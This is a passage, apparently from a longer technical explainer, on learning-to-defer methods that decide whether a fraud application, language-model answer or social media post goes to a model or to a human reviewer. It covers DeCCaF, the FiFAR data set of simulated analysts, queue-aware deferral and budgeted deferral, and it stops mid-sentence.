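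The rule goes wrong because it ignores the limit on A's time until she has none left. Under Wu and colleagues' theorem, the penalty for using her time should be between 0.05 and 0.40 higher than the penalty for using B's, and any difference in that range would send her the second application. Optimizing the assignments for the whole batch together has the same effect as finding the right penalties, and the next day's solution reflects whoever is at work then.

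Joint assignment helps only when one expert's advantage over another varies from case to case and the bank can predict that variation. If A were five points better than B on every application, the expected total would be the same whichever one A took.

### How DeCCaF assigns a batch

DeCCaF works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on past applications to estimate the probability of fraud.
2. Train a single "human expertise model" on the analysts' past decisions. Its inputs are the application's features and the identity of the analyst who decided, and its output is the chance that this analyst is right.
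3. When a new batch arrives, estimate the chance of a correct decision for every possible pairing of an application with an analyst or with the classifier.
4. Choose the set of pairings with the highest total, within the day's capacities.

Write $\hat p_{ij}$ for the estimated chance that decision-maker $j$ is right about application $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if $j$ receives $i$ and 0 otherwise. The last step is then

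$$\max_{A}\ \sum_i \sum_j \hat p_{ij}\,A_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i A_{ij} = H_{bj} \ \text{ and } \ \sum_j A_{ij} = 1$$

where $H_{bj}$ is the entry for decision-maker $j$ in that batch's row of the capacity matrix. The second constraint gives every application exactly one decision-maker. Alves and colleagues print "arg min" in their version, but their text describes maximising the chance of correct decisions, so this is evidently a slip.

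They solve the problem with CP-SAT, a free constraint solver from Google. Each application uses exactly one place, so the task is a form of the transportation problem, which standard software can solve exactly even for large batches. The knapsack difficulty that Charusaie and Samadi identified does not arise here, because the bank does not have to treat a whole group of applications alike.

The expertise model needs only one analyst's decision on each past application, which is what a working fraud team normally produces. It also learns from the whole team's decisions together, so if most analysts struggle with applicants who have just moved house, one analyst's mistakes on such cases help predict another's. The main alternative in the tests was Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick's 2023 one-vs-all method, which trains a separate model for each expert. When each analyst has made few decisions,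 these separate models have less training data than the pooled one.

### Weighting errors by their cost

Alves and colleagues set the cost of a missed fraud at 1 and the cost of a wrongful refusal at $\lambda$. Their data set came with no costs, so they inferred $\lambda$ from a target: catch as many frauds as possible while refusing 5 per cent of honest applicants. A model that meets this target refuses every application whose fraud probability exceeds some cut-off $t$. At the cut-off, the two possible mistakes should have equal expected costs, so

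$$(1-t)\,\lambda = t$$

A cut-off near 0.05 gives a $\lambda$ slightly above 0.05. The experiments used 0.057, which makes one missed fraud as bad as about 18 wrongful refusals.

They then trained both models with each past case weighted by the cost of getting it wrong, so that one fraud counted as much as about 18 honest applications. The resulting estimates are no longer ordinary probabilities. An application with a 2 per cent risk of fraud, for example, has a reweighted risk of 26 per cent.

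This works well for one application considered alone. Whoever has the best reweighted chance of being right also has the lowest expected cost. But when several applications compete for the same analyst, the bank also needs to know how much is at stake in each. The expected cost of a decision on application $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{error}] \mid x\big] = \mathbb{E}[c \mid x]\;\tilde P(\text{error} \mid x)$$

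where $c$ is the cost of an error and $\tilde P$ is the reweighted probability. If the fraud risk is $p$, the factor $\mathbb{E}[c \mid x]$ equals $p + \lambda(1-p)$. At a cost ratio of 0.057, it is 0.53 for an application with a 50 per cent risk and 0.076 for one with a 2 per cent risk, a sevenfold difference.

The printed objective sums the reweighted chances of being right but omits this factor. Suppose a senior analyst can take only one of these two applications, and a junior colleague will take the other. She would raise the reweighted chance of a correct decision by 0.10 on the riskier application and by 0.30 on the safer one. Maximizing the printed objective assigns her the safer one, which saves 0.023 in expected cost, although assigning her the riskier one would save 0.053.

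If the software follows the printed formula, it spends too much of the best analysts' time on applications where little is at stake. This would worsen DeCCaF's results in its own tests, which score every method by cost, so correcting the objective might well increase its advantage. A bank should check whether the software follows the formula before using the method. The correction only requires multiplying each estimate by a number the bank can calculate from the fraud risk.

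### Simulating nine fraud analysts

The tests use the public bank-account data, split by month. An alert model, trained on the first three months, flags suspicious applications, and the system accepts the rest automatically. Nine synthetic analysts and a classifier then share the alerts. At a cut-off chosen to flag about 5 per cent of honest applicants, the alert model flagged 52 per cent of frauds in the later months. For the bank with 1,000 applications a day, that would mean about 55 alerts, including roughly six of the eleven frauds. The system would accept the other five automatically, so no method of sharing out the alerts could catch them.

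Each synthetic analyst starts from the correct answer and sometimes gets it wrong, with a probability that depends on the application. Alves and colleagues define the two kinds of error as

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{honest}, x) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 - \alpha\, s(x)\big) \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{fraud}, x) = \sigma\big(\beta_1 + \alpha\, s(x)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and $s(x)$ is a weighted sum of the application's features and the alert model's score, with different weights for each analyst. When $s(x)$ is low, the analyst is suspicious, and so more likely to refuse a legitimate application and less likely to miss a fraud. The constants $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set the analyst's basic error rates, and $\alpha$ controls how much the rates vary between applications.

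An analyst with $\beta_0 = -1$, $\beta_1 = -1.5$ and $\alpha = 4$ refuses 27 per cent of honest applicants and misses 18 per cent of frauds on neutral applications, where $s(x) = 0$. These rates are 55 and 6 per cent when $s(x) = -0.3$, and 10 and 43 per cent when $s(x) = 0.3$. An assigner that learned this pattern could avoid giving this analyst applications with $s(x) = 0.3$.

Most features have a 30 per cent chance of influencing a particular analyst. But Alves and colleagues made all nine analysts lean towards the alert model's prediction and wrongly refuse older customers more often. They then drew each analyst's average cost from a range centred on the classifier's, but capped it at 70 per cent of the cost of refusing every alert.

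The cap has a large effect when the classifier is weak. In one scenario the classifier's decisions cost 96 per cent as much as refusing everything, so a cap of 70 per cent makes every analyst better than the classifier by design. The parameters came from an earlier month than the test. The analysts did somewhat worse in the test, but their decisions still cost less on average than the classifier's. The gap between the team and the classifier is therefore not evidence about real analysts.

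### What joint assignment saved

Alves and colleagues created a training history by sending each alert from months 4 to 7 to one analyst at random, which gave about 2,900 decisions per person. They tested two alert rates (the share of honest applicants that the alert model was set to flag) and three cost ratios, making six scenarios, each with its own team. Each scenario had 25 variations, combining five random histories with five sets of capacities. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1.

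| Alert rate | Cost ratio $\lambda$ | Classifier only | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF has the lowest average cost in every row. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4 per cent but don't name the method they compare it with. Based on the rounded figures in the table, the reduction is about 8.8 per cent against one-vs-all, 13 per cent against random assignment and 25 per cent against the classifier alone, so the 8.4 per cent is evidently relative to strong alternatives.

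At the bank, the second row's improvement over one-vs-all would be worth about as much as avoiding one missed fraud every eight working days. The alert model would miss more than 40 frauds in the same period. Sharing alerts better is still worthwhile if the software is cheap, but the bank would probably gain more by improving the alert model.

The result in the first row, where a missed fraud counts as much as 88 wrongful refusals, is inconclusive. DeCCaF beat one-vs-all in 13 of the 25 variations and random assignment in 14, about what chance would give. The expertise models also failed to predict where analysts would be right, scoring a correct decision above an incorrect one by the same analyst less than half the time.

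The same failure occurred at the higher alert rate with the same cost ratio, yet DeCCaF achieved its largest proportional saving over one-vs-all there, 15 per cent. Alves and colleagues point out that a system can gain even then by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier, whose accuracy was easier to predict. At least part of that saving may therefore not come from matching alerts to analysts' strengths.

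The 25 variations are also not fully independent, because they all use the same nine analysts and the same test period. They show how results vary with the training history and the capacities, but not whether the results would hold for a different team.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of joint assignment, because the one-vs-all method differs from DeCCaF in two ways. It trains separate expertise models, and it assigns cases greedily, moving to the next-best expert when the first choice is full. There is one hint that the assignment step matters by itself. At the highest cost ratio, the one-vs-all estimates were better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual rates of correct decisions, yet DeCCaF's costs were still 7 to 8 per cent lower.

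### A full team with nothing left over

The classifier had to take the same share of alerts as each analyst, so analysts decided roughly 90% of the alerts, even where the classifier was the better choice. The experiment is therefore a much better test of how well a system distributes work among ten decision-makers than of what to do when human time is scarce.

The bank's analysts could review 100 alerts a day. At the lower alert rate there would be only 55, so only their division among the analysts would matter. At the higher rate there would be more than 150, so the bank would have to leave at least 50 to the classifier, and much would depend on which ones. DeCCaF could choose them if the bank let the classifier take any number of alerts instead of a fixed share. The published costs do not include such a case, so they are little help in deciding whether to hire another analyst.

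### Fifty analysts and 300 scenarios

An earlier data set from the same group, *FiFAR* (Financial Fraud Alert Review), varies the amount of human time directly. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of formula to simulate 50 fraud analysts and tested several ways of assigning applications to them in 300 scenarios.

The main results table has a row for each combination of settings. "Pool" is the type of analyst on the team. "Batch size" is the number of applications in a batch, either 250 or 5,000. "Deferral rate" is the largest share of a batch that people can review, either 20 or 50 per cent. "Absence rate" is the share of analysts missing from each batch, either none or half. The $\sigma_d$ column gives the spread of individual capacities as a fraction of the average.

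Each method has two results, a loss and a score for "predictive equality". The loss adds up the errors in the test period, counting 1 for a missed fraud and $\lambda$ for a wrongful refusal. Predictive equality compares the rates of wrongful refusal for older and younger applicants by dividing the lower rate by the higher, so 1 means equal rates. The model on its own scored 0.33, so it wrongly refused one age group about three times as often as the other.

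All three methods that use analysts begin by ranking the batch by the model's fraud score. The system automatically refuses the top 5 per cent, sends the next highest-scoring applications to analysts until they reach capacity, and accepts the rest. Plain rejection learning assigns the middle group to analysts at random. A greedy version gives each application to the available analyst with the lowest predicted cost, and a joint version minimises the predicted cost of the whole batch. The greedy and joint versions use the same expertise model, so comparing them isolates the effect of joint assignment.

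The table shows the losses for mixed teams. Each figure is the average of four published results. The model alone had a loss of 918.

| Share people can review | Analysts absent | Random | Greedy | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 753 | 780 | 783 |
| 20% | Half | 761 | 783 | 779 |
| 50% | None | 751 | 782 | 767 |
| 50% | Half | 757 | 777 | 782 |

Plain rejection learning had the lowest loss in all 16 of the underlying results, at both levels of capacity. All the methods sent people the applications with the next-highest fraud scores and differed only in who received each one. So for these teams, assigning cases at random worked better than trying to match them to people. The result is not evidence against deferral based on the error gap, because none of the methods chose applications that way.

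Alves and colleagues suggest that the expertise model had too few examples of fraud to learn when each analyst would miss one. It did learn something about wrongful refusals. The greedy and joint versions reduced these, but they also caught fewer frauds, and at the cost ratio in these tests, one extra missed fraud cancels out nearly 19 avoided refusals. The nine analysts in the DeCCaF tests had about 2,900 past decisions each, including about 330 on frauds in the corresponding scenario. If the same history were divided among 50 analysts, each would have about 520 decisions, including only about 60 on frauds.

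Joint assignment's predicted loss is never higher than greedy assignment's, because it can choose the greedy arrangement if nothing is better. Its actual loss was lower in eight of the 16 results, higher in five and equal in three. When the estimates are poor, a more thorough search can find more pairings that look good only because of errors in the estimates.

Human time was also not very scarce in the experiment. Under random assignment, reviewing the first 20 per cent of applications cut the loss from 918 to about 757. Raising the limit to 50 per cent cut it only to about 754, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. The shadow price of a review place was therefore close to zero well before the higher limit. The bank can review only 10 per cent of its applications, so the range where one more place might be valuable lies below the lowest limit tested.

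### When matching did work

Alves and colleagues also tested teams with only one type of analyst. "Standard" analysts rely on the model's score and an average of about twelve other features. "Sparse" analysts use fewer features, "agreeing" ones follow the model's score closely, and "unfair" ones are more likely to wrongly refuse older customers. Each of these averages again covers four results.

| Type of analyst | Random | Greedy | Joint |
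|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 738 | 771 | 780 |
| Sparse | 759 | 758 | 742 |
| Agreeing | 815 | 888 | 796 |
| Unfair | 724 | 717 | 699 |

Joint assignment performed best with three of the four types of analyst. Alves and colleagues think this is because those three types are simpler to model. The best evidence in either set of experiments for assigning a batch jointly comes from the agreeing analysts. Both methods used the same estimates, but the joint method's loss was 10 per cent lower than the greedy method's, and greedy assignment did worse than random assignment. With standard analysts, whose habits are more complicated, both methods made results worse.

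Before changing anything, a bank could find out which situation it is in by training an expertise model on past decisions and checking whether the model predicts errors in a later month. If the predictions are poor, random assignment is safer and costs nothing.

Feedzai later turned this work into OpenL2D, a tool that lets researchers create synthetic experts with the skills and biases they choose. Feedzai (2025) announced that the tool had been published in *Scientific Data*, along with a version of FiFAR containing 50 simulated analysts' decisions on 30,000 cases. The company calls these real-world cases, although it also describes the data set as synthetic. It reports that deferral methods' performance varied widely with the team's diversity and capacity, as it did in the 2023 tests.

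### How large a batch needs to be

Joint assignment makes applicants wait while a batch fills, and larger batches take longer to fill. In FiFAR's mixed teams, increasing the batch from 250 applications to 5,000 reduced the joint method's average loss only from 779 to 776. The expertise model stayed fixed during these tests, so longer waits could not delay learning.

Wu and colleagues studied a system that keeps learning which agent is good at what. Its two agents were models trained on different features of bank customers to predict who would open a term deposit. Assigning tasks in batches of 100 gave a modest but consistent improvement over assigning them one at a time. When each agent took half the work, medium-sized batches had the lowest error. Small batches made it hard to keep to the agents' shares without poor assignments, while very large ones delayed the outcomes the system learned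 from.

Neither experiment gives a reason to wait longer than a day. Hourly batches would probably lose little here too, unless analysts' special skills were so narrow that each batch contained few suitable cases.

### What synthetic experts can and cannot show

Scoring an assignment method requires knowing what every analyst would have decided on every test case, since the method might have sent the case to any of them, and no bank has such records. Alves and colleagues found only two suitable public data sets of real people's decisions. One has decisions from a group of 22 experts on 4,374 chest X-rays. The other has 1,471 tweets labelled by 170 online workers, who each labelled 87 tweets on average.

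*A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection with more professionals but fewer cases. It contains assessments by 227 radiologists of 324 cases. Each radiologist therefore judged at most 324 different cases, about a ninth of the number of decisions per analyst that DeCCaF learned from.

Synthetic analysts solve the problem of missing answers and let a researcher change one thing at a time. The agreeing and standard teams in FiFAR show how much the value of matching depends on predictable habits, which would be hard to establish with real staff. Synthetic analysts can also expose a weak method. If an assigner cannot learn habits that follow a fixed formula based on features available to it, a bank has reason to doubt that it will learn more complicated ones from the same amount of data.

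A success is harder to interpret, because researchers choose how skilled the analysts are and how much they differ. The simulation also gives the analysts knowledge that the classifier lacks. Suppose half of all applications with certain features are fraudulent. A classifier that sees only those features can be right on at most half of them. If researchers create an analyst's decisions by taking the correct answers and changing 20 per cent of them, the analyst is right on 80 per cent. Real analysts may also have extra knowledge, for instance from telephoning the applicant, but in the simulation researchers assume how much it helps.

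Each synthetic analyst's errors are also independent of the others' given a case's features. In a real team, a new kind of forgery might fool every analyst, and reassigning the case would then not help. The analysts in these tests also never tire, learn or change their habits. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) relaxes this last assumption by making a simulated expert's accuracy follow curves measured from real image annotators, though the individual decisions are still artificial.

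In the simulation, the correct answer is also available for every application. Leitão and colleagues say that correct labels independent of the human reviewers are often impossible to obtain. When an analyst refuses an applicant, the bank usually never learns whether the account would have been used for fraud, so it cannot tell which refusals were wrong. Wrongful refusals are the errors that FiFAR's expertise model was able to learn about. A real bank might have to open some accounts that its analysts wanted to refuse, or pay for second reviews, before it could train the same model.

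Alves and colleagues say that a working system would need data from real experts and that researchers should prefer such data when they are available. They add that their formula may exaggerate bias. It makes an analyst's error rate rise or fall steadily with each feature, so a strong weight on a feature that correlates with age can make the analyst more biased against older people than the designer intended.

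### When the best analyst gets the hardest cases

Under random assignment, every analyst sees a similar mix of cases, so a manager can compare their error rates directly. Joint assignment gives analysts different mixes, so their error rates are no longer directly comparable. Alves and colleagues warn that a highly skilled analyst may receive the hardest cases and then look worse in a performance review than a colleague with easier ones.

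Suppose two analysts share 100 alerts equally and half the alerts are hard. The senior analyst is right on 98 per cent of the easy alerts and 80 per cent of the hard ones, and the junior on 95 and 60 per cent. With random assignment, their expected accuracy is 89 and 78 per cent. Joint assignment gives the senior all the hard alerts, where her advantage is larger, and the junior all the easy ones. The team's accuracy rises from 83 to 88 per cent, but the senior's falls to 80 and the junior's rises to 95, so a manager who compared only their individual accuracy would wrongly rank the junior higher.

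The assigner's own data also get worse. If the junior never receives a hard alert, the bank cannot tell whether he is improving at them, and the expertise model will keep relying on old decisions. Alves and colleagues propose occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, for fair evaluation and for retraining.

In this example, reserving a tenth of each analyst's work for random cases would lower the team's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but comparing analysts reliably would take a long time. An analyst who handles 50 alerts a day would see about 100 random ones in a month, and at the fraud rate in the simulated history, only about 11 would be fraudulent. That is too few to tell an analyst who misses one fraud in ten from one who misses one in five. The bank could instead compare analysts on all their cases after adjusting for difficulty, but the adjustment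 would depend on the same kind of estimates used to assign the cases.

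## Deferring into a live queue

Joint assignment makes applicants wait for a batch to fill, and a daily limit can leave analysts with unused time. If 120 applications deserve review on Monday and 80 on Tuesday, a strict cap of 100 a day sends 20 of Monday's applications to the model and leaves 20 review slots unused on Tuesday. If the extra 20 applications can wait overnight, the analysts review all 200.

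Some researchers model limited capacity as waiting time. An expert can always accept one more case, but each one makes later cases wait. The system decides whether to defer each case as it arrives, based partly on how many are already waiting. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies this problem in customer service, where a chatbot handles each task first and a human agent takes over when necessary.

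### The cost of joining the queue

In the model of Saketos and colleagues, a language model answers a stream of questions and gives a confidence level for each answer. One way to measure confidence is to ask the same question 20 times, take the most common answer and count how many of the 20 match it. The system uses the confidence level and the length of the queue to decide whether to return the answer or defer the question to an expert. It incurs a penalty of $c_e$ for each wrong answer, $c_{\text{exp}}$ for each review, and $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round for each question in the queue.

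Let $h_j$ be the share of answers at confidence level $j$ that are right. Returning such an answer has an expected error cost of $c_e(1-h_j)$. Deferring the question costs $c_{\text{exp}}$ and also leaves the queue one question longer. Write $W_{t+1}(b)$ for the lowest expected cost from the next round onwards if $b$ questions are then waiting, and $C$ for the number that experts can finish before that round. The full cost of a deferral is then

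$$M_t(b) = c_{\text{exp}} + \mathbb{E}\big[W_{t+1}(\max\{0, b+1-C\}) - W_{t+1}(\max\{0, b-C\})\big]$$

Saketos and colleagues call this the marginal cost of deferral. The best policy defers when the expected error cost is higher:

$$c_e(1-h_j) > M_t(b) \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad h_j < 1 - \frac{M_t(b)}{c_e}$$

If an error costs 10 and the marginal cost of deferral is 1 when the queue is empty, the system defers every answer that has less than a 90 per cent chance of being right. If the marginal cost rises to 3 when the queue is long, the threshold falls to 70 per cent. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right has an expected error cost of 2, so the system defers it when the queue is empty but returns it when the queue is long. The marginal cost works like a shadow price that changes with the backlog.

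A computer can find $W$ by working backwards from the last round. That round is also simple enough to calculate by hand. If experts finish one question per round with probability $\mu$, a question that joins $b$ others waits for an average of $(b+1)/\mu - 1$ further rounds, so

$$M_T(b) = c_{\text{exp}} + c_{\text{hold}}\left(\frac{b+1}{\mu} - 1\right)$$

In their main experiments, Saketos and colleagues set the error cost at 1, the review cost at 0.25, the holding cost at 0.03 and $\mu$ at 0.35. With these values and a queue that holds at most eight questions, the last-round threshold is 69 per cent when the queue is empty, 35 per cent when four questions are waiting and 9 per cent when seven are. Thresholds in earlier rounds are no higher, because an earlier deferral also delays questions that have yet to arrive.

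### How KL-PBD learns whom to trust

The rule depends on how accurate the model is at each confidence level, which is unknown at first. The system can estimate this accuracy only from reviewed questions, because it gets no feedback on the answers it returns without review. A deferred question provides no feedback until it reaches the front of the queue.

This makes simple averages risky. If the first few reviewed answers at some level are right by chance, the system may stop deferring at that level. It then gets no more evidence about that level and never corrects the mistake. Saketos and colleagues ran an algorithm of this kind 100 times on one set of mathematics problems. Its loss exceeded the best policy's by between 11 and 10,658, and the excess was largest in the runs that deferred least.

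Their own algorithm, KL-PBD, uses a cautious estimate instead. The letters refer to the Kullback–Leibler divergence and to "pessimistic Bellman deferral", after the standard equation for working backwards through a sequence of decisions. In each round it does the following:

1. Add the results of any reviews that experts have finished.
2. For each confidence level, calculate the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the reviews.
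3. Treat these low figures as the truth and work out the marginal cost of deferral at the current backlog.
4. Defer if the expected error cost, based on the low figure, exceeds that marginal cost.

If a share $\hat h_j$ of the $n_j$ reviewed answers at level $j$ were right, the low figure is the smallest $q \le \hat h_j$ that satisfies

$$n_j\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h_j, q) \le \log T + \log\log T$$

where $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how poorly an accuracy of $q$ fits the observed share, and $T$ is the total number of rounds. Over 100,000 rounds, a level with 20 right answers out of 20 gets a figure of only 0.50. A hundred out of a hundred raises it to 0.87. The system therefore keeps deferring a little-known level until it has enough reviews, though less often when the queue is long.

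Caution can also make the algorithm defer too little. If it underestimates the model's performance everywhere, it predicts a greater future need for the experts, which makes their capacity more valuable to save. It may then return the model's answer in a case that the best policy would defer.

Saketos and colleagues measure performance by regret, the expected extra cost over all $T$ rounds compared with a policy that knows every $h_j$ and faces the same queue. With $K$ confidence levels, they prove that KL-PBD's regret is at most of order

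$$\frac{K\log T}{\gamma} \qquad\text{or, in the worst case,}\qquad \sqrt{KT}$$

The first bound applies when every level's accuracy is at least $\gamma$ away from the policy's thresholds. Exact ties are also allowed, since both choices are then equally good. The second bound needs no such separation but is stated without its logarithmic factors. If the number of questions grows a hundredfold, the worst-case total extra cost grows about tenfold, so the average per question falls to about a tenth of what it was. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

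These bounds cover only the extra loss from having to learn. The comparison policy uses the same confidence levels, so if those levels poorly predict which answers are wrong, an algorithm can have low regret and still make many errors.

### Results on three sets of questions

The experiments used grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics problems (NuminaMath) and questions from medical entrance and professional examinations (MedMCQA). Two small Qwen3 language models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, answered them. No people took part, and the "expert" always supplied the correct answer from the data set.

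The table shows regret after 100,000 questions, where 1 is the cost of a wrong answer. KL-PBD+ is a variant that needs less evidence before it stops deferring. "Trusts the score" means treating the share of agreeing answers as the true accuracy. The last column shows KL-PBD+ with the queue left out of its decisions, so it counts only the review cost.

| Questions and model | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Trusts the score | Uses simple averages | Ignores the queue |
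|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4 billion | 100 | 35 | 256 | 426 | 71 |
| NuminaMath, 4 billion | 424 | 108 | 232 | 1,057 | 4,985 |
| MedMCQA, 4 billion | 100 | 40 | 2,579 | 2,237 | 5,248 |
| GSM8K, 0.6 billion | 288 | 94 | 146 | 1,468 | 2,228 |
| NuminaMath, 0.6 billion | 452 | 159 | 529 | 1,264 | 21,540 |
| MedMCQA, 0.6 billion | 106 | 75 | 1,501 | 2,443 | 21,832 |

KL-PBD+ has the lowest regret in every row, though the proofs above are for the original KL-PBD. The original does worse than trusting the score in two rows. The score is a fairly good guide to accuracy on the mathematics problems, so there is less to gain from learning. It is a poor guide on the medical questions, where the larger model's answers were right only 79 per cent of the time even when all 20 agreed, and accuracy varied little with the score below full agreement.

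Learning eventually leads to less regret than trusting the score, because the regret from trusting the score grows in proportion to the number of questions. For the smaller model on GSM8K, KL-PBD's regret was still slightly higher after 200,000 questions, at 318 against 298 for trusting the score. At 1,000 applications a day, a bank would need 200 working days to reach that number, and its applicants and fraudsters might well have changed by then.

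Ignoring the queue did little harm in the first row, because the larger model was right on about 95 per cent of those questions and the queue was almost always empty. The harm is much greater when experts are slow. Saketos and colleagues varied the experts' speed over 50,000 medical questions answered by the larger model:

| Chance that experts finish a question in a round | KL-PBD+ | Same method, ignoring the queue |
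|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 585 |
| 0.35 | 39 | 3,074 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 8,605 |

When experts finish every question before the next one arrives, no queue forms and the two methods are identical. At the experts' slowest speed, ignoring the queue leads to as many as 17 extra wrong answers per 100 questions. Both tested methods that ignored the queue kept it full 41 to 56 per cent of the time, and a full queue carries a penalty of 0.24 per round, nearly as large as the penalty for a review.

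The size of this penalty depends on the holding cost. In a simulation with an error cost of 2, raising the holding cost from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the average queue from 2.8 questions to 0.2, the share of questions deferred from 50 to 23 per cent, and the share answered correctly from 91 to 81 per cent. A bank that chooses a holding cost for applicants' waits is therefore also choosing how many mistakes to accept in exchange for shorter waits.

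### When the expert can be wrong

Assuming that experts are always right simplifies the rule, because the model's chance of error then equals the error gap. Real analysts make mistakes, so the two differ. Suppose an error costs 10, the queue is empty with a marginal deferral cost of 1, and the model has an 85 per cent chance of judging an application correctly. The rule calculates an expected error cost of 1.5 and defers. But if analysts are wrong on 10 per cent of such applications, deferral reduces the expected error cost by only 0.5, which is less than the deferral cost of 1.

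Replacing the model's error rate with the error gap would correct the formula, but the system would then need to learn how often the analysts are wrong. It cannot learn this from their reviews, because the algorithm treats each review as the correct answer. When an analyst is wrong and the model is right, the algorithm records the error as the model's. The bank would need independent evidence, such as what customers later did with their accounts.

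### Moderating posts while they wait

A social media platform cannot leave every doubtful post undecided until a reviewer is free. In 2023 Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a system in which the model immediately decides whether to keep or remove a post, and a reviewer may later reverse the decision. Waiting for review therefore causes harm only if the model's first decision was wrong.

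Their system classifies each new post, decides whether to admit it to the review queue, and chooses which waiting post a reviewer should see next. Each post has a type, such as text or video, and a post of type $k$ attracts views for a lifetime of $\ell_k$ periods. Let $r_k$ be the expected loss per period if the model makes the better of its two choices for that type. Without a review, the expected loss over the post's lifetime is $r_k\ell_k$.

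Platforms commonly send posts to review when their average predicted harm is near the borderline, but this can select the wrong posts. For example, one type of post might usually be worth keeping, with a harm of −2 per period, but have a harm of +10 one time in ten. Its average harm is −0.8, so the platform keeps it, and the rare harmful posts cause an expected loss of 1 per period. A second type is equally likely to have a harm of +0.1 or −0.1. Its average is on the borderline, but reviewing it saves only 0.05 per period.

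When the loss rates are known, Lykouris and Weng use a rule called BACID. It admits a post if

$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k(t)$$

where $Q_k(t)$ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, for $K$ types and a longest lifetime of $\ell_{\max}$. With two types and a lifetime of 200 periods for both, $\beta$ is 0.05. If text posts are equally likely to have a harm of +1 or −1, then $r_k$ is 0.5 and the system admits a new one as long as no more than five are waiting. If videos have a harm of +1 in 95 per cent of cases and −1 in the rest, the model removes them all and $r_k$ is only 0.05. The system then admits a video only when no other video is waiting.

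Reviewers next turn to the type of post with the largest product of queue length and review speed, starting with the oldest post. The rule doesn't require forecasting how many posts will arrive or how many reviewers will be on duty. If reviewers go home, the queues grow and the system admits fewer posts.

Lykouris and Weng prove that BACID's average loss per period exceeds that of an idealised benchmark by an amount of order $\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$. The excess can grow in proportion to $\ell_{\max}$ for a policy that reviews nothing or one that admits every post to the queue. Admitting every post fails because the queue grows until posts reach the end of their lifetimes before anyone reviews them. In a simulation where the number of reviewers fell from nine to two for a fifth of the time, BACID stayed close to the benchmark. A policy that knew the arrival rates and staffing levels but ignored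 the actual queue did much worse.

The excess loss does not disappear with more data, unlike the average regret of KL-PBD, mainly because the benchmarks differ. Lykouris and Weng compare their system with one that reviews admitted posts immediately, which no real queue can do. KL-PBD is compared with a policy that also has to wait for experts.

### Making room for types nobody has reviewed

If the platform doesn't know how harmful each type is, it can use the highest plausible value of $r_k$ in the admission rule, though this may not be enough in content moderation. Like KL-PBD's pessimism about the model, this optimism about the value of a review leads to more reviews when evidence is scarce.

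Lykouris and Weng simulated 100,000 periods in which 95 per cent of videos were harmful, but the system was not given this figure. Text posts had lifetimes ten times as long as videos, so more of them were queued for review, and reviewers always worked on the longer queue. They therefore never reviewed a video, and the system left every video up because it had no evidence about them.

KL-PBD avoids this problem because the language model's answers are fixed, and reviews only help the system decide when to defer. On the platform, a review also improves the model's decisions about every later post of the same type that nobody reviews. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a separate queue with room for one post. A post can enter if the evidence doesn't show whether its type is better kept or removed, and reviewers always take the post in this queue first. This adds a loss from learning whose main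 term is of order $K\ell_{\max}/\sqrt{T}$ per period, which shrinks the longer the system runs. Another version learns from the features that posts share, so its guarantee does not get worse as the number of types increases. All the versions assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

### A fixed stock of consultations

Some organisations buy expert time in advance. A bank might pay an outside firm for 2,000 consultations to cover the next 20,000 applications. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of limit. A deferral at time $t$ costs $c_t$, the model's decisions are free, and the total $\sum_t c_t$ may not exceed a budget $B$ given to the system at the start.

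Their comparison policy uses the same rule throughout and only has to meet the budget on average. If every deferral uses the same amount of the budget, it is the threshold policy that defers a fixed share of cases, here 10 per cent. If the amounts differ, the policy should compare the gain from each deferral with the amount it uses. A case with a gain of 0.15 that uses half a consultation is a better use of the budget than one with a gain of 0.20 that uses a whole one.

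The system has to learn to predict from a case's features how well the human and the model would each do and how much the human would cost. Reid and colleagues adapt an earlier algorithm that uses the highest rewards and lowest costs consistent with the evidence. Their method assumes that the human's and the model's rewards both follow a simple statistical form, such as logistic regression, but unlike the two queueing models, it does not assume that the human is always right.

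They also consider two kinds of feedback. Sometimes the system learns only how the chosen decision turned out. In other settings it can also check what the model would have achieved, as when an investment firm later calculates how a rejected portfolio would have performed. Evidence about the model's performance then keeps accumulating even while humans make the decisions. A bank has neither kind of feedback for applicants it refused, because it rarely learns whether they would have repaid.

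Like an average budget, a total budget doesn't limit the number of deferrals on any one day, so it suits prepaid services better than a team with fixed daily hours.

### Keeping to a share with a virtual queue

Wu and colleagues borrow the mathematics of queues for a problem in which nothing waits. To hold each agent $a$ to its target share $\alpha_a$, the system keeps a running total for that agent, called a virtual queue, and updates it after every task:

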